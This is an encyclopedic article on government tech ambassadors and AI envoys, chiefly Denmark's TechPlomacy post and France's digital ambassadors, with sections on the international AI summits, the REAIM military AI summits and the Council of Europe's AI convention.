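# Tech ambassadors and AI envoys in foreign ministries around the world

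## What tech ambassadors do, and Denmark's post since 2017

A tech ambassador is a diplomat who represents a government to technology companies and in international talks on technology rules, rather than to a single country. Denmark created the first such post in 2017. Other foreign ministries have since appointed their own diplomats for technology, cybersecurity and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI), under many different titles.

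An ordinary ambassador goes to a particular country. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty behind most embassy practice, two states agree to exchange missions, the host state approves the candidate, and the ambassador presents credentials on arrival. A thematic ambassador, such as a tech ambassador, goes through none of these steps. The home ministry alone grants the title, which mainly helps the holder get meetings. The holder's tasks and powers depend on the mandate the government gives the post.

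A company cannot receive an ambassador in the legal sense, because the convention covers relations between states. Google cannot accept credentials, grant immunity or send a diplomat home, and a chief executive who refuses a meeting breaks no diplomatic rule. Any legal protection a Danish diplomat has in California comes from the United States government.

The post of cyber ambassador is slightly older than that of tech ambassador. Cyber ambassadors deal with the security of computer networks and with how states behave in cyberspace, and many took on AI later. The US State Department appointed a coordinator for cyber issues in 2011, Germany's foreign ministry appointed a commissioner in 2013, and Australia named a cyber ambassador in November 2016. Some governments prefer a special envoy, someone they appoint for one task or theme, often for a limited time and not always from the diplomatic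 service. According to DiploFoundation's *Tech Diplomacy Practice in Bay area report* (2023), "cyber diplomacy" and "digital diplomacy" compete and overlap with "tech diplomacy", the term practitioners use for their dealings with companies.

Much of the AI work of these diplomats has gathered around the AI summits, a series of government meetings:

- November 2023: Bletchley Park, Britain
- May 2024: Seoul, South Korea
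- February 2025: Paris, France
- February 2026: New Delhi, India

REAIM is a separate series of summits on responsible military use of AI. The first was held in The Hague in February 2023, followed by Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

### Why Denmark created the post

Anders Samuelsen, then Denmark's foreign minister, announced the plan in January 2017. He said Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries", according to The Local's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role* (2017).

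He made the case at greater length in HuffPost, shortly before flying to Silicon Valley on his first American trip as minister. He argued that Denmark could not work out from home what machine learning, big data or driverless cars would do to its politics and economy. It needed people close to the firms and universities building them, in Shenzhen as well as in California. He also thought Denmark had something to offer, since the European Commission had ranked it first in its 2016 index of digital economies, though he admitted that the country was short of IT specialists and that many of its companies had barely begun to digitise. Embassies were to send information home to the people working on health, energy, transport and the labour market as much as to the foreign policy staff. He called the initiative TechPlomacy, a name the ministry now also uses for the department that runs it.

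Trade was also a consideration. Several of the world's biggest IT companies had decided to open facilities in Denmark, which Samuelsen cited as a sign of how much technology already mattered to export and investment policy. By June 2017, according to Reuters' *Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage* (2017), technology was one of five priorities of Danish foreign policy, alongside national security, Brexit, the Arctic, and a combined priority of migration, instability and terrorism. Later Danish ministers talked more about democracy and the duties of technology companies.

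### Casper Klynge, 2017 to 2020

The ministry named Casper Klynge tech ambassador on 26 May 2017, and he started on 1 September. He was a career diplomat serving as ambassador to Indonesia, and had earlier been posted to Kosovo and Afghanistan. About 55 people had applied for the job, according to Adam Satariano's *The World's First Ambassador to the Tech Industry* (New York Times, 2019), the fullest account of his posting.

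Klynge's mandate was global and had few thematic limits, covering security policy, cyber issues, development aid, export and investment promotion, and Denmark's work in the EU and other international bodies. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs later summarised the work as two tasks in *The TechPlomacy Approach*. Staff raise Danish authorities' concerns and questions with the companies, as an embassy would with its host government, and try to move international technology policy towards Danish interests and values. The daily subjects ranged from terrorist material online and digital taxation to deep fakes and self-driving cars. Klynge could not regulate or fine anybody, and he often had to explain to executives that he worked separately from Margrethe Vestager, the Danish politician who was then fining technology companies billions of dollars as the EU's head of antitrust.

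The ambassador had a presence in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing, according to *Introducing TechPlomacy*, a page for Danish readers in the United States. By 2019 the team had about 11 people: seven in California, three in Denmark and one in China. The ministry first housed its California diplomats in the premises of the Danish Chamber of Commerce, as Eggeling (2024) learned on a visit described in *Fieldnotes from the Bay*.

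Klynge's main difficulty was getting access to top executives. In two years he never met Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Sundar Pichai of Google or Tim Cook of Apple. He told Satariano that it took nine months to get a meeting with a senior executive at one of the largest companies, which he would not name. They had agreed beforehand on topics including taxes, cyber security and misinformation. When Klynge arrived, staff offered him a tour of the headquarters. The executive turned up later, complained briefly about European regulation, said there was no time for the meeting and left. As Klynge was walking out, the executive phoned and asked him to wait, then came back with a bag containing a company T-shirt and cap.

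Klynge's tone had hardened by the summer of 2018, when he said in Mountain View Voice's *Denmark’s ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice*, "In the beginning we were playing nice." In that year's Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy was found to have obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and Klynge still heard executives at other firms insist that the scandal had nothing to do with them. He called his post a "foreign policy experiment". The Danish diplomats whom Eggeling met in 2024 remembered Zuckerberg's first appearance before Congress, in April 2018, as the turning point, because the industry could no longer deny its political responsibility afterward.

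Some companies did engage with Klynge. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, spoke with him regularly. A Facebook spokesman admitted that the company had needed a few meetings to understand the role's purpose, and described the later contact as good and constructive. Chinese companies, to Klynge's surprise, were readier than American ones to discuss politics. Where he could not reach top executives, he talked to junior staff, former employees, smaller competitors and campaign groups, and his team reported what it heard in cables to ministries in Copenhagen. This reporting may have been the office's most useful work in those years, although outsiders cannot easily check how the ministries used it.

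The one concrete success Satariano recorded came in 2018, after terrorists killed a Danish citizen in Morocco and a video of the murder spread online. Klynge quickly reached people at Facebook and Google to have it taken down. Both companies already banned such footage, so Denmark probably benefited only by getting the video removed faster.

Klynge left at the end of February 2020 to become Microsoft's vice president for European government affairs. According to The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to get new tech ambassador*, he told the newspaper Politiken that he had found it difficult to get the companies into meaningful discussions. GovCon Exec reported that he later spent nearly two years at the Danish Chamber of Commerce and then joined the security company Zscaler.

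### Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, 2020 to 2026

In August 2020, after a gap of about half a year, the ministry appointed Anne Marie Engtoft Larsen (now Meldgaard). At 33, she was the youngest person ever to become a Danish ambassador, and she came from the World Economic Forum rather than the diplomatic service. Jeppe Kofod, then foreign minister, wanted a "tech version 2.0" with clearer goals. The first written strategy followed in February 2021. Euronews later summarised its themes as the social responsibility of the big companies, the protection of democracy, and security.

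Her best-known project was Tech for Democracy, which Denmark launched in 2021 in the run-up to the first Summit for Democracy, convened by the United States. More than 200 governments, companies and civil society groups joined. They produced a non-binding Copenhagen Pledge and more than ten "action coalitions", working groups on matters such as online harassment of women and reliable information during elections. The project also led to a Digital Democracy Initiative, with 300 million Danish kroner for 2023 to 2026, which helps civil society in developing countries and crisis regions use technology, including AI, and cope with its abuse.

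Denmark pressed for a common EU "digital diplomacy", and in July 2022 the member states agreed on one and decided to open an EU office in San Francisco. The Danish foreign ministry counts this among its main results and stresses that all 27 members backed the idea. Most of the evidence for Denmark's role comes from Danish sources. In a September 2022 Politiken interview, listed in the ministry's *TechPlomacy in the news*, the ambassador claimed credit for laying the groundwork.

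On 1 August 2023 the ambassador's base moved from Silicon Valley to Copenhagen. Lars Løkke Rasmussen, by then foreign minister, explained in *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement* that technology questions played a growing role, "particularly in EU". Meldgaard added that relations with the American companies had matured enough for her team in California to handle the daily work. The ministry had already stopped mentioning Beijing in its descriptions while Kofod was minister, so two offices remained. When Eggeling visited the Palo Alto office in spring 2024, it had five diplomats and two interns, and the ambassador divided her time between Palo Alto and Copenhagen.

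The second strategy, *A Responsible Technological Future for Denmark and the World*, appeared in May 2024. It has four priorities: political dialogue with the technology industry, responsible governance of new technologies, cooperation on technology in security policy, and global norms and partnerships. It put more emphasis on Europe than the first strategy had. Meldgaard told Euronews that she wanted Europe to become a "tech superpower", and the ministry promised to convene leading European technology companies and to help start-ups grow at home. It also planned closer ties with Brazil, India and Kenya, and short fellowships in Silicon Valley for officials from partner countries.

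On AI, the ministry committed to pressing Danish priorities in international forums and directly with the leading companies, and to addressing both short-term and long-term systemic risks. It planned to do much of this through the EU, by helping member states agree on a common position and then promoting it in the UN. The test case in 2024 was the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles for digital technology that UN members adopted that September and that provides for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. If Denmark's post has produced a result on AI, the compact is the best candidate, though an indirect one, since the EU negotiated as a bloc and many other governments worked on the same text. Having a tech ambassador did not guarantee a country a seat at the AI summits. Denmark had had one since 2017 but was not among the 28 countries that, along with the EU, signed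 the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023.

Denmark made more extensive diplomatic arrangements for quantum technology than for AI. The 2024 strategy provided for recruiting one AI specialist, whereas under its national quantum strategy Denmark set up an international quantum hub inside the foreign ministry. The hub was to negotiate cooperation with other leading countries, represent Denmark in EU and NATO discussions, and attract foreign companies. The ministry could build on a 2022 agreement with the United States and on a group of 13 like-minded countries whose principles for cooperation Danish officials had helped to shape.

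### The vacancy

Meldgaard left in 2026 to become chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish quantum company, but the exact date is unclear. Her World Economic Forum profile, *Anne Marie Meldgaard*, gave her new title by April, yet the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs staff chart of 5 August still listed her as head of TechPlomacy. The chart of 21 August lists Louise Lund Henneberg as acting head. Staff charts often lag behind events, so Meldgaard may well have left months earlier.

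Henneberg is a career diplomat who used to lead the quantum hub's team. V2 Security's *Louise Lund Henneberg*, a conference biography, lists her as acting deputy director, so it is unclear whether she also uses the ambassador's title. An earlier stand-in, Ditte Bjerregaard, did use it, and is listed as "Acting Tech Ambassador" in IDSF's *Ditte Bjerregaard*, a speaker profile from 2023 or later. No permanent successor to Meldgaard had been publicly announced by early December 2026. The successor will probably have to start by writing a strategy, because the 2024 priorities ran only until 2026.

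The August charts also show TechPlomacy as an ordinary department, grouped with security policy and economic security. Its head reports to the political director, Eva Marie Frida Barløse, who reports to the state secretary for foreign policy, Lotte Machon.

### How far the model has spread

In *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, the ministry says that more than 30 countries attend the yearly Cyber and Tech Retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area, which Denmark runs with Australia. The figure includes any country that sends a cyber ambassador or another senior official, so it is not the number of countries with tech ambassadors.

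More than 20 countries took part when the retreat began in April 2019, according to the ministry's *Cyber and Tech Retreat*. Officials meet for a day or more to question executives of the large companies, specialised security firms and academics about new technologies and gaps in regulation. In 2022 the two hosts turned the group into a formal network of cyber and tech ambassadors, again with more than 20 countries, as the ministry recorded in *KPI 10*.

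DiploFoundation found 63 countries with some presence in Silicon Valley in 2023. According to Eggeling, close to forty governments and international bodies had given a technology brief to an office or part of a consulate on the West Coast. Most of them chose something more modest than an ambassador. Austria and Brazil made technology a special task of their consuls general, and Japan works through a trade organisation. In 2019 Denmark could still describe itself as the only country with a dedicated tech ambassador posted abroad, but since August 2023 its ambassador has been based in Copenhagen.

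### Criticisms of the post

Critics attacked Denmark's rhetoric before its diplomats had done anything. Vanian (2017), in *Denmark to Appoint a ‘Silicon Valley Ambassador’*, wrote that governments were beginning to treat companies "like they are actual nation states", and critics have since objected that sending an ambassador to a business gives it the standing of a sovereign government. In the interview *Ambassador to the Stacks* (2019), the news site VentureBeat asked Klynge why he treated technology giants like superpowers. He answered that Google or Facebook had more impact on his life than many countries did.

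The comparison between tech companies and countries rests partly on a weak argument. Samuelsen noted that some companies had market values above the GDP of most nations, and Reuters placed Denmark's GDP of about $310 billion between the values of Facebook and Oracle. But GDP is what a country produces in one year, while market value is what investors will pay for all of a company's future profits, so the two numbers measure different things. A better argument is that some business owners can make decisions that matter greatly to governments. In the 2024 strategy, the ministry recalled that a private business owner had been able to decide whether Ukraine's army had internet access at the front. A government can hardly ignore someone with that power, whether or not it calls its representative an ambassador. Kofod told the critics that the post existed "to make sure that democratic governments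 set the boundaries for the tech industry", and the mandate gave the companies no new rights.

The doubt about Denmark's leverage over tech companies is harder to answer. Denmark had 5.8 million people in 2019 and accounted for less than 0.3 percent of Facebook's users. Jovan Kurbalija, the director of DiploFoundation, told Euronews that Denmark "cannot negotiate AI rules with the tech companies", because that is the EU's responsibility. He thought cyber security was the only policy area in which member states could still make their own laws.

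Danish officials accept the point about size but say they work through Brussels. Klynge argued that a member state has a say in EU rules on privacy, competition, content and tax, which the companies care about. Smith said the appointment had given Denmark "outsized influence". This is a reasonable defence, but it places Denmark's leverage in Brussels and leaves mostly listening and reporting to be done in Palo Alto. The ministry seems to have reached much the same conclusion when it brought the ambassador home in 2023.

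Both permanent ambassadors left for companies in fields that their office had dealt with. Klynge joined the firm whose president had been his most accessible contact. That president had praised him in the New York Times about six months earlier, and the praise counts for less because of the move. Meldgaard moved to a quantum company from the department that had built up the quantum hub. In September 2026 she called for more Danish and European investment in the field and warned of foreign takeovers (Computerworld, *Dansk kvante-virksomhed*, 2026). Priya Guha, once Britain's consul general in San Francisco, made a similar move and was a partner in a venture capital firm by 2019.

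The usual defence of such moves is that the post needs people who know the industry, and that some of them will later go to work in it. In 2024 the ministry promised to recruit outside technology experts. In *New crew, (almost) same mission*, a post on Microsoft's blog four months after he joined the company, Klynge described his old role as boosting "dialogue and understanding between technology giants and governments". Moving to Microsoft is a smaller change for a go-between than for someone whom Kofod had presented as part of an effort to set limits on the industry.

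## France's digital ambassadors and its envoy for the 2025 AI summit

France named its first "ambassador for digital affairs" (*ambassadeur pour le numérique*) on 22 November 2017, less than three months after Casper Klynge started work as Denmark's tech ambassador. The French post grew out of older ones, and its holders have spent more time dealing with other governments and other parts of the French state than with Silicon Valley. *Quel ambassadeur pour le numérique en 2025 ?* (2025), a study by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, traces the post to 2005, when Bertrand de La Chapelle became an adviser for international negotiations on the internet. A year later he was a thematic ambassador and special envoy for the "information society", the UN's term at the time.

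### How AI got into the title

David Martinon took over these negotiations in 2013 as a special representative, with a mandate limited to internet governance (the rules and bodies that keep the internet's addresses and technical standards working). In 2015 the ministry added cyber security and gave him the title of ambassador for cyber-diplomacy and the digital economy. His mandate grew to include terrorist material online and the manipulation of information in 2017, when he received a simpler title. About three weeks later Jean-Yves Le Drian, then foreign minister, published France's first international strategy for digital affairs.

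AI became part of the mandate under Martinon's successor, Henri Verdier. The French foreign ministry's *Rapport d'activité 2019* lists five areas of work, starting with new technologies, "notably" AI, although cyber security and terrorist content take up far more of its pages.

By mid-2025 the government was considering adding AI to the ambassador's title. Renaissance Numérique advised against it because the new name might narrow a broad post to a single subject, but the government made the change that December. The post remains broad, at least on paper. Two months after the change, the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' web page *Digital Diplomacy* (2026) still listed internet governance, cyber security and the protection of children online alongside AI.

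### What the ambassador coordinates

The ambassador's first task is to work out a common position on digital questions with the other parts of the French state that have a stake in them. These include the justice, armed forces, economy, culture and interior ministries, the national cyber security agency (ANSSI), the defence and security secretariat, the secretariat for European affairs and the directorate that runs the state's own IT. The ambassador then defends that position abroad. In 2019 Verdier made 35 trips and visited more than 20 countries.

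The ambassador cannot give any of these bodies orders and has to rely on persuasion. The post is under the minister's authority, within the ministry's general secretariat, and is one of about twenty thematic ambassadorships for subjects such as global health and sport. Verdier started with three staff, and by June 2025 the team, including him, had seven full-time equivalents. Renaissance Numérique described the post as a poorly identified "object" that other departments often only half listened to, and that some bypassed altogether on cyber security and disinformation. The same study credits Verdier with getting colleagues to consult him early, because they knew his public statements committed France.

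### David Martinon and the Paris Call

Martinon was a career official with no background in technology. He had been President Nicolas Sarkozy's spokesman and then consul general in Los Angeles. He left the digital post to become ambassador to Afghanistan.

His main achievement was the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which President Emmanuel Macron presented on 12 November 2018, while Paris was hosting the UN's Internet Governance Forum and the first Paris Peace Forum. It is a short, non-binding text with nine principles. Supporters promise, among other things, to protect the core infrastructure of the internet, help prevent foreign interference in elections, stop the theft of trade secrets, and keep private companies from hacking back at their attackers.

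The Paris Call was new in allowing companies and campaign groups to sign alongside states. At the UN, governments negotiate the rules of conduct in cyberspace, and that autumn they were splitting into two rival working groups, one backed by the United States and the other by Russia. By the time of the Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères' 2019 report, the Paris Call had the support of 78 states, 634 companies and trade associations, 343 civil society organisations and 29 public authorities.

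The absence of several of the states most capable of cyber attacks weakened the list of supporters. The United States joined only in 2021, and Russia and China have stayed out. The text also provides no way to check whether supporters keep their word.

Renaissance Numérique calls the Paris Call Martinon's best-known achievement, but elsewhere in the same study it credits Verdier and ANSSI together. The dates suggest that Martinon deserves more of the credit, because Verdier, though appointed by decree on 24 October 2018, took up the post only on 15 December, a month after the launch. Verdier recruited supporters and ran the platform through which they kept in touch.

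### Henri Verdier, 2018 to 2025

Verdier came from outside the diplomatic service. He had founded three companies, led the French government's open data office and then headed its central IT directorate. He and Nicolas Colin had argued in a 2012 book that Google and Facebook grew by opening some of their resources for others to build on and keeping part of the resulting value. He thought a state could do the same for the public good.

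He tried a small version of this at the foreign ministry with digital commons, which are shared resources, such as Wikipedia or open-source software, that anyone can use and a community maintains. In 2019 his team published four open tools against disinformation, including a program that looked for fake Twitter accounts and a site where volunteers sorted political advertisements on Facebook. In 2020, according to the ministry's *Synthèse du rapport d'activité 2020*, he brought together government departments and European developers to start a commons that tracks changes to large online services' terms of use. Its public archive lets regulators and journalists see what changed. It is hard to tell from the ministry's own reports how much anyone used these projects.

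Verdier explained his approach to digital sovereignty under oath on 10 March 2026, after leaving the post, at a parliamentary inquiry into France's dependence on foreign technology. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 2* (2026) records that he counted open software, open standards and commons among the tools of digital sovereignty. He argued that they do not give France control of the whole system, but they stop any single company from seizing it. He was wary of simply building French giants, saying that "it is not enough to change the nationality of the tyrant."

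His model was India, where the state requires banks to offer free, standard connections for payments. More than 600 private payment services use these connections and compete with one another. Google runs one of the largest but owns neither the data nor the infrastructure, so it cannot shut the others out. In Bangalore, a rickshaw drivers' union commissioned its own booking app, built on a similar open standard, for about €5,000 instead of paying Uber 40 percent of its members' income.

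Verdier told the inquiry that Europe had let others define the goal in AI. He said it was stuck in a race for size, assuming that one or two gigantic systems would inevitably win, while China, India and many European researchers saw a different future. The claim about China is doubtful, since the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released a model with a trillion parameters in July 2025. But his case for commons does not depend on that claim, because the danger of a single owner is greater if the largest systems do win.

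Verdier favours regulation at the European level but is scathing about the EU's AI Act. He described it as 450 pages that nobody could explain any more, and blamed lobbyists who make everything more complicated. He preferred the EU's laws on online services and digital markets, which he found elegant and short. He argued that Europe has to act together, recalling that Google closed its news service in Spain when Spain alone tried to make it pay publishers, but began paying once the whole EU had legislated.

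His diplomatic work on AI began in 2019. He led the foreign ministry's contribution to the Council of Europe committee whose studies prepared the way for the organisation's 2024 treaty on AI. He also worked on the Global Partnership on AI, a forum that France and Canada proposed in 2018 and that started work in 2020 with France and 13 other states. Later he ran the working group on global governance for the Paris AI summit. This was the AI work for which he was most directly responsible, and the summit's declaration also addresses global governance.

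Verdier was in a stronger position than most ambassadors when companies had something to lose. After a gunman broadcast his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Verdier negotiated with governments and internet companies over the Christchurch Call, a set of promises to remove terrorist content. They launched it two months later. The companies then agreed to make their joint counter-terrorism forum more independent of its founders, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. In November 2019 Verdier launched a network of European digital ambassadors. By 2025 it was meeting formally twice a year, and a core of six or seven countries were in touch every week. He told the inquiry that when he started, other Europeans had smiled at French talk of digital sovereignty. At his last meeting, one of them joked that Donald Trump had turned the British into Europeans and the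 Europeans into Gaullists.

He now directs the foundation of Inria, France's national institute for computer science.

### Clara Chappaz and Adrien Abecassis

Clara Chappaz was the first of France's digital ambassadors to have AI in her title, under a decree of 10 December 2025. She had run French Tech, the government's support programme for start-ups, from 2021 to 2024, and was then minister for AI and digital affairs until 5 October 2025. As ambassador she no longer made domestic policy. Her Paris Blockchain Week speaker biography, *Clara Chappaz*, describes the job as leading France's positions in the G7, G20, UN and OECD and representing the country at technology summits, such as the one in India.

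Her appointment raised a conflict-of-interest question earlier than the Danish ones did. In November 2025, before the decree, she had asked France's ethics authority for public officials, the HATVP, whether she, as a former minister, could set up a consulting firm. The HATVP's *Délibération n° 2025-388 du 16 décembre 2025* (2025) allowed it on certain conditions. She could not work for companies she had supervised or contracted with as minister, or lobby her former departments until late 2027 and October 2028. The authority also asked her to consult it before taking any client in AI or digital technology. It did not examine whether the firm was compatible with being an ambassador, because the law leaves that to her superiors. It is unclear whether she went ahead with the firm.

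Chappaz held the post for eight and a half months. On 24 August 2026 the cabinet named Adrien Abecassis to succeed her, as the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had proposed (Satellifacts, *Adrien Abecassis*, 2026). Chappaz became Macron's adviser on digital affairs, AI and France's appeal to investors. FW.MEDIA's *L'ELYSEE, VIGINUM, SANOFI, SPORE.BIO, CAILABS* (2026) reported the move on 4 September, so it is unclear whether she had started the new job before the cabinet replaced her.

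Abecassis's appointment returned the post to a diplomat. He had also advised a French president, according to *Adrien Abecassis*, a profile by the Brussels research centre CERRE, and he came from the Paris Peace Forum, where he directed policy. By early December there was little public record of his work as ambassador, so any results on AI are still attributable to his predecessors.

### Why the Paris summit had its own envoy

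In 2024 Macron chose Anne Bouverot, rather than his digital ambassador, as his special envoy for the AI Action Summit of February 2025. She had led the GSMA, the association of mobile phone operators, and had just co-chaired a commission that advised the government on AI.

The likely reasons are that only the president's office could bring together heads of government and chief executives, and that an ambassador with a handful of staff already had the UN, the EU and internet governance to cover. Macron's office had also driven France's large digital conferences since 2017. Renaissance Numérique welcomed the office's role but thought it reduced the ambassador's influence, since Verdier was left mainly with one working group.

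That group was one of five. The others dealt with AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, and trust in AI. Guillaume Poupard, a former head of ANSSI, led the group on trust. The summit had its own general secretariat, but its press office used a foreign ministry address, so the envoy's operation was never wholly separate from the ministry. Officials also wanted finished projects to show. More than 100 teams applied within four working days for the "Convergence" challenges, and a jury from several ministries picked 35, according to info.gouv.fr. One project simulated online debates in which an AI agent intervened to reduce polarisation.

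### The declaration and the money

France and India co-chaired the summit on 10 and 11 February. Its non-binding declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, set out six priorities, including widening access to AI, avoiding market concentration in a few companies, encouraging uses of AI that are good for jobs, and limiting its environmental harm. The declaration also reaffirmed UN members' agreement, in the Global Digital Compact, to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

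Fifty-eight countries signed the summit's statement at first, including China, India and Denmark, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The US government gave no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

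Most of the money was for building AI. Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in France, largely private and largely for data centres. There was $400 million for public-interest AI. This was the starting fund of Current AI, a new foundation financed by philanthropies, companies and the state, though The Big Whale's *Clara Chappaz* presents it as a French government investment. Chappaz, then the minister, steered a coalition of 91 partners on AI's environmental impact.

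### Did the summit sideline safety?

Several prominent researchers and executives thought the summit was a missed opportunity, including Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had just led an international scientific report on AI risks. The summit's declaration praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety but only "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. At Seoul, leading AI companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks in time for Paris. The Paris summit was the obvious place to check whether they had, but the declaration included no such check.

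Bouverot and her colleagues replied that they had deliberately widened the agenda to cover AI's potential benefits as well as its dangers, and that safety was part of the work on trust. Days before the summit, France had also announced a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA. The institute is good evidence against the charge that France ignored safety, but governments still left Paris with no new safety commitments from the companies.

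Bouverot and Poupard now co-chair France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, according to the council's undated list of members.

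## Ambassadors in the Netherlands, Switzerland, Estonia, Germany and Australia

Denmark built its post around technology companies, but the Netherlands, Switzerland, Estonia, Germany and Australia all started with diplomats for cyber security and took up AI later. Of the five, only Australia clearly added AI to the cyber ambassador's job. The Dutch government appointed a separate AI envoy, the German foreign ministry assigned AI to its economic diplomats, and a ministry other than the foreign ministry leads most of Switzerland's work on AI.

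| Country | Title | Created | Holders | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Ambassador-at-large for cyber affairs (earlier "security policy and cyber") | 2018 | Timo Koster, 2018–2020; Nathalie Jaarsma, 2020–2023; Ernst Noorman, from summer 2023 | Unclear |
| Netherlands | Special envoy on AI | 2026 | Harry Verweij, from 2026 | Harry Verweij |
| Switzerland | Special envoy for cyber foreign and security policy; later head of the digitalisation division | About 2018 | Jon Fanzun, to about 2021; Benedikt Wechsler, from about 2021 | Unclear |
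| Estonia | Ambassador-at-large for cyber diplomacy | 2018 | Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, 2018–2021; Tanel Sepp, 2022–2025; Helen Popp, from 2025 | Helen Popp |
| Estonia | Ambassador-at-large for digital affairs | 2020 | Nele Leosk, 2020–2024 | Unclear |
| Germany | Commissioner for cyber foreign policy, usually called cyber ambassador | 2013 | Dirk Brengelmann, from 2013; then Norbert Riedel and Thomas Fitschen; Regine Grienberger, about 2020–2024; Maria Adebahr, from 2024 | Unclear |
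| Australia | Ambassador for cyber affairs and critical technology | 2016 | Tobias Feakin, from January 2017; Brendan Dowling, May 2023–August 2025; Hugh Watson (acting), to October 2025; Jessica Hunter, from October 2025 | Jessica Hunter |

### The Netherlands

The Dutch cyber post began as part of security policy. Jaarsma was "Ambassador at-Large for Security Policy and Cyber", according to Lawfare's *Nathalie Jaarsma*, while the title of her successor, Noorman, covers only cyber affairs. Noorman was a generalist. He had spent the 13 years before taking the post as ambassador to Burkina Faso, Suriname, Afghanistan and Colombia, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Ernst Noorman*. Dutch ambassadors usually move on after three or four years, so he may have left by now.

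In 2023, the Government of the Netherlands listed AI alongside disinformation and cybercrime as a challenge for the foreign ministry. By 2026, it thought AI needed its own diplomat. Harry Verweij, the country's first special envoy on AI, is responsible for carrying out its International AI Strategy. In an interview with the government, he described his work as strengthening international cooperation, reducing strategic dependencies and making sure that people develop and use AI responsibly.

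Verweij is more interested in power than in technology. He pointed out that governments are already making strategic decisions about who gets access to the most advanced models. He conceded that Europe is unlikely to invest as much as the big technology companies, but those companies need the Dutch semiconductor industry around Eindhoven. The region is home to ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. When asked what success would look like, he said he hoped others would see the Netherlands as a "constructive and reliable international partner on AI". This aim is modest and hard to measure, and he has not been in the post long enough to show results.

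### REAIM, the military AI summits

The main Dutch contribution to AI diplomacy, the first REAIM summit, predates the envoy's post. The Netherlands held the summit with South Korea in The Hague in February 2023. Foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra and defence minister Kajsa Ollongren were the Dutch hosts. Jaarsma held the security and cyber post, but it is unclear how much of the preparation she led.

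The summit ended with a non-binding "call to action". Its supporters agreed that humans must remain responsible and accountable for decisions when armed forces use AI. They invited governments to write national strategies and principles for military AI and to share what they learned. The call did not ban or restrict any weapon. More than 50 countries backed it, including the United States and China. The hosts had not invited Russia.

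In Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" that was more specific in places, for example on keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it but China did not. That December, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. The resolution is probably the most solid result of the process, because it brought the subject to a body where every country has a vote.

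Support then fell. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, signed the declaration on the day, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Three weeks later, RSIS (2026), an international studies school in Singapore, put the number at 40. An undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. Governments often sign such texts late, so the first count exaggerated the fall, but 45 is still well below the total in Seoul. This was also the first of the summits at which neither the United States nor China endorsed the outcome.

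The A Coruña text (REAIM, 2026) contains 20 principles. Its opening paragraph lists the benefits of military AI, such as keeping soldiers out of danger and protecting civilians better, before the risks. Supporters affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training for operators. They also encourage one another to share information on national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", so each government decides how much to reveal.

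The change of American government is a likelier explanation for Washington's refusal to sign than these principles themselves. Washington had accepted similar language twice before, and the new administration had also refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier. RSIS doubted that there would be a fourth summit and argued that any further meeting would have to produce more than another document.

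### Switzerland

Around 2018, the Swiss foreign ministry appointed Jon Fanzun as its special envoy for cyber foreign and security policy. Benedikt Wechsler took over these issues around 2021 as head of a new digitalisation division. His mandate was broader and included promoting Geneva as a place to negotiate digital rules. It is unclear whether he still runs the division.

Thomas Schneider, rather than either of these men, led the work on AI for which Switzerland is best known. He has the title of ambassador but heads international affairs at the Federal Office of Communications. The office belongs to the Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications (DETEC), so he does not report to the foreign ministry.

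### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Schneider chaired the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which wrote the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The committee started work in 2022, and the member states negotiated the treaty there with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. They settled the text in March 2024, and the first governments signed it in Vilnius that September.

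Countries that join the convention promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess the risks of AI systems and give people a way to complain when a system seriously affects their rights. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

The main dispute was over whether the binding duties should cover private companies. The United States wanted them to cover only public bodies, and Britain, Canada and Japan were sympathetic. The European Commission wanted companies included, as they are in the EU's AI Act. Campaign groups wanted the same, but from early 2023 the negotiators drafted the text in sessions closed to them.

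Schneider's committee found a compromise that let both sides sign. Every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It must also address the risks from all other companies, either by applying the convention's duties to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. A government that wants to require very little of its AI companies can therefore join without changing much.

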